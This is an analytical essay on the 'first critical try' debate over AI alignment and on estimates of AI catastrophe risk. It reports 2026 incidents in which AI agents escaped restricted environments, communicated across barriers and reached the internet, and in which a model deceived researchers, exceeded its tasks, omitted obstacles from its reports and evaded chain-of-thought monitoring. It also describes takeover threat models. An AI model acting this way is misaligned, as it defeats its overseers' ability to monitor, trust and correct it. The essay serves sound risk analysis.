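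Yudkowsky imagines people who can go back four years whenever an AI destroys everything. He thinks they would discover which ideas about alignment work within a hundred years, which allows 25 attempts. Even if they learned nothing from their failures and each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 93 per cent. He thinks that in reality people have too few tries and too little time, since he expects five more groups to be able to build such a system within two years of the first.

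Yudkowsky (2026) gave a fuller version in May, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He argues that a project can depend on a single attempt even when it contains many smaller ones. A new shoe company, for example, can redesign its shoe many times but usually gets only one chance to stay in business. He complains that critics misread him as saying that people can learn nothing from weaker AI.

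A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated "first" and "critical" as separate properties of a try. A try is "first" to the extent that it differs in important ways from everything before it. Launching an eleventh identical space capsule is hardly a first try, even if the astronauts are new. A try is "critical" if its failure would be unacceptable. People can make a try less of a first by running realistic tests beforehand, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring.

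### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky uses three historical cases to challenge the usual reasons for confidence. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Because no technician could reach the lander, engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. A remote repair system can itself break, so it doesn't guarantee access to a distant machine. An AI company that relies on retraining a faulty model has the same problem if the fault interferes with retraining, and a superintelligence might also interfere on purpose.

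NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded as the probe prepared its engine. NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly, had flown earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no ground test fully reproduced 11 months of slow leakage without gravity. Yudkowsky adds that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood its probe. He also thinks the step from a harmless AI to one that could kill everyone is much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space.

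He uses the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began to build around 1929, to argue that experience can mislead. On his account, the French prepared to fight the First World War again. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because their commanders calculated that a German army would move through it slowly enough for France to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through too quickly for that, and France had no second chance to build the forts.

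Commenters disputed this history. One, citing the military historian Bret Devereaux, replied that the forts did what the French wanted. The planners hoped to avoid another four years of attrition along the whole border, so they built the line to steer the German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it in one decisive battle, which the French then lost. Yudkowsky answered that war games had revealed the weakness in the Ardennes and that the high command disregarded them. He is right about where the plan failed, since the Germans broke through at Sedan, just beyond the forest. But his answer changes the lesson. If the French got the warning they needed from the war games, their mistake was failing to act on what they knew, not learning the wrong thing.

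Another commenter described a similar failure before the Chernobyl accident. At least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how a reactor of that type could explode. The authorities considered the repair too expensive, so they told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions. However, the control room did not display the figure operators needed to recognize those conditions.

Yudkowsky chose cases that failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often single attempts fail. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, succeeded, which makes it a partial counterexample. In each of his cases, someone also survived who could try again or help. NASA flew copies of Mars Observer's instruments on later probes, and France's allies liberated it in 1944. After a worldwide catastrophe, there would be no allies to help.

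A former aerospace engineer among the commenters offered CubeSats, very small satellites that universities often build, as a broader sample. Up to about 2009, roughly half of them never made contact after launch or failed within days. The engineer thinks the failure rate later fell to around 20 per cent mainly because some companies launched many copies of one careful design and beginners could buy parts that had already flown. Inexperienced builders often fail at first, but they do much better once somebody has been able to try again.

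### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith thinks that having only one try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Someone who drinks from a bottle of water also has only one try, because if the water contains a deadly poison, he will never learn from his mistake. This doesn't worry anyone, since the water almost certainly contains no poison.

Carlsmith adds that people do learn from failures that stop short of disaster, for instance by catching an AI that tries to take control. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew nearly the whole mission without landing. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that nobody can rehearse like this with AI, and he points out that this is a separate claim from saying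 that a critical try will happen.

He ties the critical try to the moment when AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage over people, and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | Who could take over | What a disaster requires | Prospects for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from others | That agent tries | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any one agent |
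| Coordinated | Several agents working together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, though people might block coordination |
| Short-term correlated | Several agents acting separately within a short time | All of them seek power in that time | Harder still, because blocking coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlated | Several agents acting separately over a long time | All of them seek power over that time | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

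Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they work towards the same goals, so a million copies of one model could hold a unilateral advantage. He thinks people should try to prevent any single agent from ever holding one. The obvious method is to have other AI systems restrain each agent, such as by using a superintelligent defender against a superintelligent hacker. But the restrained system and the systems restraining it may then hold a coordinated advantage together. Yudkowsky expects such systems to make a deal with each other that excludes people.

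People could reduce this danger by using guards that have no aims of their own, or by preventing the agents from communicating privately. Carlsmith considers the second an important defence against systems only somewhat better than people, but difficult to achieve with highly superintelligent ones. It is already difficult with present systems. In autumn 2026 OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its defences, and the agents found ways to communicate across the barriers between them, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

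The correlated kinds require no communication. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, and people can repair the damage unless ten or more of them seek power in the same month. If each independently has a 1 per cent chance of seeking power that month, the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If a war makes power easier to seize and raises each system's chance to 10 per cent for that month, the chance that ten or more do rises to about 55 per cent. Carlsmith mentions wars, natural disasters and the sight of another AI making a bid for power as possible triggers.

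People may not know when the critical try is happening, because the odds of a successful takeover could rise gradually from one model to the next. A well-behaved AI might also build a stronger one that is misaligned, so there may be several critical tries. The commenter from the AI Futures Project thought people would have about a two-thirds chance of passing one critical try if having to succeed the first time were nearly the only difficulty. At those odds, the chance of passing two independent tries would be about 44 per cent.

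One of Carlsmith's commenters made a different objection, that people could lose control before any AI gained a decisive advantage. They might start a process and, because of competition or habit, not stop it even though they could.

### How much weaker systems can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) replied to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He disagrees that they can learn nothing about it beforehand, and he thinks Yudkowsky often treats the first claim as if it implied the second. Researchers can already experiment on small-scale examples of alignment failures, and they have standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they know they cannot yet meet. Christiano also expects AI to become more intelligent gradually, so developers can keep training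 it along the way and never have to rely on a method working across one enormous jump.

Another researcher, Sam Marks, made a similar complaint in 2022 and restated his view in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2026 post. Marks expects a series of critical tries, one at each level of ability, until a catastrophe happens or people can hand over to AI systems that will manage the rest well. The risk at each level depends on what people have done with weaker systems by then. They can test alignment methods on them, strengthen the world's defences, and have them do useful research. He thinks a forecast that leaves out this earlier work will be substantially worse.

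Yudkowsky replies that earlier attempts can teach engineers something without teaching them enough. Lessons from earlier missions kept Mars Observer from failing sooner, but they did not get it into orbit. He also sees an obstacle specific to AI. Any experiment that people can survive involves a system too weak to kill them, and a system that reasons well will know that it is too weak. Its behavior then does not show what it would do with more power, just as lending a man ten dollars does not show whether he would steal a billion. Ordinary machines don't pose this problem. Engineers can test a space capsule with a dummy of the right weight because the capsule will fly the same way whether or not it carries an astronaut.

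Simple arithmetic shows how both sides could be right that weaker systems teach a great deal. If *n* faults would be fatal in a superintelligence, and work on weaker systems has removed each with probability *t*, independently of the others, the chance that none remains is *t*ⁿ.

| Chance of removing each fault (*t*) | 2 fatal faults | 10 fatal faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 35% |
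| 0.99 | 98% | 90% |

If *t* is 0.9 and there are ten faults, experiments on weaker systems raise the chance of survival from almost nothing to about a third. That makes them extremely valuable, but they would still probably not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Nobody knows *n* or *t*, and we cannot work them out from Yudkowsky's analogies. One commenter said, and Marks agreed, that the dispute is about how much carries over from weaker systems, and that the post contains no argument that could settle it for AI. This objection seems right to methodical optimists and pessimists alike, because the moon landing is no better a guide to *n* and *t* than Mars Observer is.

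"AGI Ruin" did contain one argument about how many alignment problems will appear only in more capable systems. An AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers is itself an alignment problem, and it appears only once a system is capable enough. If about half of the other problems appear after this one, they will first arise in systems that may already be deceiving their developers. Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, and that once they have solved it they can study the rest. This is a good reply as long as researchers can tell a solution from a method that only teaches a model to hide its aims better, since the two would look alike.

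Gradual progress helps only if the earlier steps reveal something about the later ones. One commenter noted that a physicist who fears a bomb will ignite the atmosphere learns little by first testing one a tenth of the size. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a forum post, is more hopeful because researchers knew before they set off the first nuclear bomb that it would not ignite the atmosphere. It adds that engineers don't need to build a bridge a hundred times to know that it will stand. Both examples show that theory can take the place of trial and error, but they are less reassuring about AI, where the theory is much weaker.

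Christiano also concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. They will have to act on careful reasoning instead.

### Whether an AI also gets only one try

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post asked why the same argument does not also count against the AI. The AI will never have taken over a world before and cannot rehearse under real conditions, and people may shut it down if it fails. Both sides in a war get one attempt, but a plan can still work, as Germany's did in 1940. One commenter pointed out that a weaker player has a better chance in a single game than in a best-of-five series, so people should prefer a single contest if the AI is the better player.

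A defender of Yudkowsky compared the AI to an adult who has to win one game of chess against a baby. Another commenter objected that a computer can check a chess plan completely, but human society is too complicated for that. The comparison also assumes an enormous gap in ability, while the first AI to make a serious attempt may be barely capable of succeeding.

A better reply is that people have to stop every attempt, while an AI's failure may not prevent further attempts. People may not notice the failure, or may shut down one system while others remain free to try. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, seven independent attempts have a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. People could also lose without the AI winning, for example if it released a deadly virus and then could not keep its own machines running.

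But people who catch an AI trying to seize power can tighten their defences, so later attempts need not have the same 10 per cent chance of succeeding. One commenter feared instead that later AI systems would learn how to succeed from a string of clumsy attempts, while companies treated each attempt as an ordinary security problem.

The objection doesn't remove the danger, but it gives a misaligned AI a reason to be cautious, as in the earlier calculation about the off switch. An AI that waits for better odds gives people more time to discover its aims, but it may also be much stronger when it acts.

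### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped training its most capable models again in September 2026, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had its agents attack its defences. They escaped from restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found, and said that no route to the internet was trivially easy for an agent to use while evading OpenAI's monitors.

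In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a similar account from the New York Times. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short on keeping to its task, getting permission for its actions and communicating with users, according to *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* (UA.News).

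These are real corrections. The tests exposed a fault, and a company in a fierce race cancelled a model that it had expected to be a major improvement. It could have decided otherwise. In several of the AI Futures Project's war games, the people playing chief executives overruled AI systems that warned they could not reliably align their successors and asked for more time. But an 11-day pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a year-long one, so it is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if safety required a year.

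Correction also depends on noticing the fault in time. According to UA.News, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website on 18 June, and the company took almost three months to report it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. That same month, METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in the company's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two reviewers had not verified the repairs.

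In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement on the company's own scale. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, even though communication with users was one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some of them, was better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. He still thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions can catch particular escape attempts for now.

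All these corrections were made to models below the critical level, which could not have stopped OpenAI from pausing their training or cancelling a release. A system with a decisive advantage might hide the fault, copy itself elsewhere or damage the tools people needed to repair it. Yudkowsky can accept every success of 2026 and still expect the method to fail on such a system. Christiano and Marks can reply that each success leaves people better prepared for it.

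### What would change minds

Another well-handled pause would therefore do little to change either side's view. Measuring how well knowledge carries over from one generation of models to the next would be more useful. One team could hide faults in each new model, and a second team could search for them using only methods it had developed on weaker models. If the second team found 90 per cent of the faults in one generation, 70 per cent in the next and 40 per cent in the one after, Christiano and Marks would have good reason to lose confidence. They should also lose confidence if a model secretly interfered with its own retraining, or if a company saw a fault as serious as GPT-6.1's and released the model anyway.

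Yudkowsky should become more hopeful if the share stayed close to 100 per cent over several large increases in ability. He should become more hopeful still if researchers could predict, from a model's internal workings, what it would do when convinced it could seize power and get away with it, and those predictions kept coming true as models grew stronger.

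## Estimating the chance of a catastrophic first build

Nobody has yet measured how much of what people learn from weak AI systems will apply to a superintelligence, so any probability of a catastrophic first build is partly a guess. Splitting the guess into factors shows what it depends on. If someone builds a superintelligence, it takes control permanently only if

- a serious fault in its aims survives testing,
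- the fault leads the system to seek control, and
- people cannot correct it.

The chance of all three is the product of their probabilities. A pessimist might choose 0.95, 0.9 and 0.95, which gives about 81 per cent. An optimist might choose 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives about 1.8 per cent. These inputs are invented, but people who have thought hard about the subject could defend either set. Each of the pessimist's inputs is at most 4.5 times the optimist's, but the result is about 45 times as high.

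A person can think each step is more likely than not and still not expect catastrophe. Someone who gives each of the three steps 70 per cent gets 34 per cent overall, and three equal factors must each exceed 79 per cent for their product to pass one half. The error claim is slightly easier to satisfy because it assumes a serious mistake. If that mistake is an undetected fault in the system's aims, the first factor is 1, and the results become 86 per cent for the pessimist and 6 per cent for the optimist.

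The factors are not independent. If researchers understand their systems poorly, faults are more likely to survive testing and people are less likely to be able to correct them. Suppose someone thinks the pessimist and the optimist are equally likely to be right. If she averages their numbers for each factor and multiplies the averages, she gets 0.625 × 0.55 × 0.625, or about 21 per cent. The correct answer is the average of their final estimates, 81 and 2 per cent, which is about 42 per cent. Her mistake is to use the average chance that people cannot correct a fault, when she needs the chance that they cannot correct one that has already survived testing and led to an attempt at control. If a fault has got that far, the pessimist was probably right, so the last factor rises from 0.625 to 0.91.

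### A fault tree for superintelligence

Engineers use fault trees to organize this kind of reasoning. The analyst puts a disaster at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. If the disaster requires several events together, she joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, she uses an OR gate and calculates the chance that at least one happens.

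Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. Catastrophe requires six conditions:

1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People build an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
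5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

The capacity claim contradicts the first two conditions, and Barrett and Baum cite Bringsjord as doubting those conditions. The other four conditions largely overlap with the three factors, but they make explicit two ways catastrophe might be avoided. A very intelligent AI might come to see reasons to cooperate, or it might hold back because it fears the consequences. Barrett and Baum report that other writers dispute both possibilities.

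The fourth condition is the most useful for studying human error. Under it, Barrett and Baum list five ways builders could fail to give an AI safe goals. The builders may not try, may start from a mistaken theory, may implement a good theory wrongly, or may face interference from an adversary. The fifth category covers everything else. Mistaken theory and faulty implementation roughly match the earlier distinction between wrong beliefs and slips. An analyst with probabilities for each category could therefore separate the risk from honest mistakes from the risk from negligence and sabotage.

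Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they consider many of them highly uncertain. They are also unsure which gates to use. Builders might protect a system by giving it safe goals, keeping its goals stable as it improves, leaving it open to correction or taking some other measure. Catastrophe requires all four measures to fail if any one of them is enough to prevent it, but only one to fail if all four are necessary. If each measure fails independently 30 per cent of the time, an invented figure, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent, in the first case and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, in the second. Better estimates for the separate measures would not show which case applies.

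It is also easy to confuse OR and AND gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they explain that both must fail. If each has an even chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of overall failure is 75 per cent under the first version and 25 per cent under the second.

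Fault trees work well for nuclear power stations, where engineers know most of the ways a pump or valve can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical method assumes analysts can identify failures in advance. That assumption is a poor fit for systems that do many kinds of work in open-ended surroundings and can hide their own errors. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, the paper reports that there is no agreement on the best way to model AI risk and that most work on catastrophic risk is still qualitative. Barrett and Baum's fault tree is now ten years old, and there is still no accepted set of numbers to put in it.

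### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which could happen without extinction. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

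| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that won't seek power in unintended ways than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
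| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Small increases in those figures would be enough to produce this change. For example, raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent gives just over 10 per cent.

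Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises resemble the three factors, and multiplying his probabilities for them gives about 10 per cent. That figure better reflects his 2021 view of the risk once people can build such systems and want to. It may understate the danger from a superintelligence, because the systems he considers need to outperform people only at certain powerful tasks. He says his numbers would be higher if he assumed sufficiently advanced systems.

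His reasons for the lower figures are mostly that developers and governments could correct problems. He thought it plausible that penalizing visible power-seeking during training would help a lot, and he expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems unless systems deceived the testers. He also expected a good number of warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster. A disaster of that size would cost about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina but fall far short of disempowering humanity, and governments might respond with recalls, laws and bans. However, he also expected less responsible developers to take risks and pressure the rest to follow.

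Carlsmith doubts that his figure is precise. When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood. He notes that he works and socializes mainly with people who worry about AI, which may raise his estimates. He is also generally skeptical of forecasts that describe a very specific future.

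Long chains of premises can push an estimate down. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so they may give 90 per cent to a step that deserves 99. Six steps at 90 per cent give 53 per cent, while twelve give 28, so an analyst can lower the estimated risk by dividing the same story into more steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People may also treat the premises as more independent than they are, because they fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. And catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if researchers build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

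As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. But he had deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

If a company announced that its new system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, it would be a mistake to simply believe the number, even if the company were honest. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that such a figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

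P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the company's argument contains a serious flaw, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the company did more work and lowered its figure to one in a billion, the true risk would hardly change unless the extra work also made a flaw less likely.

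A 1 per cent chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though a mistake there can kill. Roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

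"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of an error of theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. A geologist who left out radioactivity today would be making an error in her model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

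Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One study put the risk that a collider in New York State would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion for each year of operation. The study's argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3 per cent. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the study's reasoning after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived for so long, but people can only observe such a history on planets that have survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

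The calculation depends heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use for colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That number could easily be wrong without the danger being serious, because there was never much reason to expect a disaster. There are positive arguments that a superintelligence might seek control, so 10 per cent is much less far-fetched in that case.

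Independent arguments reduce the risk a great deal. If a second, independent argument for the company's system also has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If a flaw in both still means a 10 per cent risk, the overall risk falls to about one in 100,000. But the arguments are not independent if, for example, both assume that the system is not hiding its aims.

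Doubt also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's implies a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the argument has a 30 per cent chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. The overall estimate is then 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 72 per cent, which is still alarming. Estimates in the middle move much less. Someone who starts at 10 per cent, and doesn't know whether a flaw has made that estimate too high or too low, has little reason to change it.

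Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They point out that nobody knows of any way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Building a superintelligence lacks that symmetry, because a company can't lose control of a machine it hasn't built. Delay may still have other disadvantages, such as leaving the first build to someone less careful.

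### First attempts in other fields

Past first attempts offer another way to estimate the risk, if some of them are similar enough. The first atomic bomb is the closest in its stakes. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

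Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a detailed calculation in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the test. The reaction can spread only if fusing nitrogen releases energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation, so they compared the two rates. Where they lacked measurements, they chose assumptions that favoured ignition, and they still found that the losses were greater at every temperature. They nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

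Los Alamos badly misjudged the Castle Bravo test in March 1954, although many of its physicists knew the subject as well as anyone alive. The bomb's designers expected the lithium-6 in its fuel to feed the explosion and treated the lithium-7 as almost inert, but fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, which produced more fuel. As Ord and colleagues describe, the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

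The calculations had different purposes, which partly explains why only one failed. Konopinski and his co-authors were trying to set a limit, so their details could be wrong as long as the errors overstated the danger. The Castle Bravo designers were trying to predict the actual yield, and they left out an important reaction. A safety case for a superintelligence would be more convincing if it set a limit in the same way. But setting a limit requires a theory of which quantities matter, and nobody has one for the aims of a trained model.

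Rockets provide far more cases. Counts vary with the period and the definition of failure, but roughly a third to a half of new orbital rockets have failed on their first flight. Companies new to the business have done worse than experienced ones. The first Ariane 5 exploded in 1996 because of a leftover piece of code, and SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008. But after enormous spending on ground tests, the Saturn V worked on its first flight in 1967, and so did the Space Shuttle in 1981, with two people on board.

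None of these is a fair reference class for the whole question. Rocket failures show that serious faults often survive years of testing by capable engineers, which bears on the first of the three factors. But most rocket faults stop the rocket from working, and a fault that did the same to an AI would prevent it from being a superintelligence. Rocket engineers can also study the wreckage and launch again. The atomic bomb is a closer match on the last factor, since nobody could have corrected a burning atmosphere, but a superintelligence might behave differently when tested, and nitrogen does not. Castle Bravo is good evidence that experts can leave something important out of a model, but little evidence of how often they do.

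The record of survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose people have tried 20 new technologies that might have destroyed the world, and all proved safe. If each had carried a 5 per cent risk, the chance of surviving all 20 would still have been 36 per cent. If one had destroyed the world, nobody would be alive to count it. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same flaw in the collider argument.

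*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the 1986 launch of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which was not a first attempt. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned against the launch without large statistical trials to draw on, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that managing risk unavoidably involves disputed, imprecise probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good answer to people who want to ignore AI risk until somebody can measure it, but it doesn't establish which rough estimate to use.

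### What surveys of experts have found

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues answered at least some questions. The results of the December 2024 survey were not published until September 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

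In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions) to make forecasts and try to persuade one another.

| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
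| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | median 10%, mean 18% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | median 0.38% |

The median among AI researchers doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but this may exaggerate the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift can double the median, and the mean rose by less than two points. The mean is higher than the median in each survey because a minority gave very high answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that in 2023 between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

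The wording of the question clearly affects the answers. The second group in the table considered only one route to disaster, the loss of control, yet gave it a higher probability than the first group gave to all routes together. If the groups had similar views, these answers are inconsistent, because one route cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Mentioning a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an even larger effect on dates. Researchers' median forecasts differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about AI doing most human professions or automating all labour.

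The average also depends on who replies. Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part in the 2024 survey. If the rest would have given an average of 5 per cent, the true average would be 6.3 per cent, not 18. Nobody knows what they would have said, and worried researchers are not necessarily the most likely to answer, so the error could go either way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) contains an extreme example of self-selection. People who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 per cent before it began, in answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey.

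The superforecasters' low figure deserves some weight because they have forecast well in the past. But their record comes from questions that resolve within a few years, and they did badly at predicting AI progress. In 2022 their median forecast gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached it in July 2025. The specialists did a little better, at 8.6 per cent.

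More discussion did not resolve the disagreement. The institute later had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend about eight weeks examining one another's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. This suggests that the disagreement is not mainly due to one side being unaware of the other's arguments.

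Some newer surveys cover different outcomes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless people introduce more safeguards. But harm could count as catastrophic if it caused over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and by Carlsmith's figures a single hurricane has exceeded the financial threshold. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a researcher could hold that view with a risk estimate of either 5 or 50 per cent.

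### Individual estimates

Named individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collects figures from secondary lists, gives 99.9 per cent for Yampolskiy, over 95 per cent for Yudkowsky, and less than 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. It notes that these people do not all mean the same thing by "doom". Christiano's listed figure of 46 per cent was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but he put the chance of an AI takeover at only 22 per cent.

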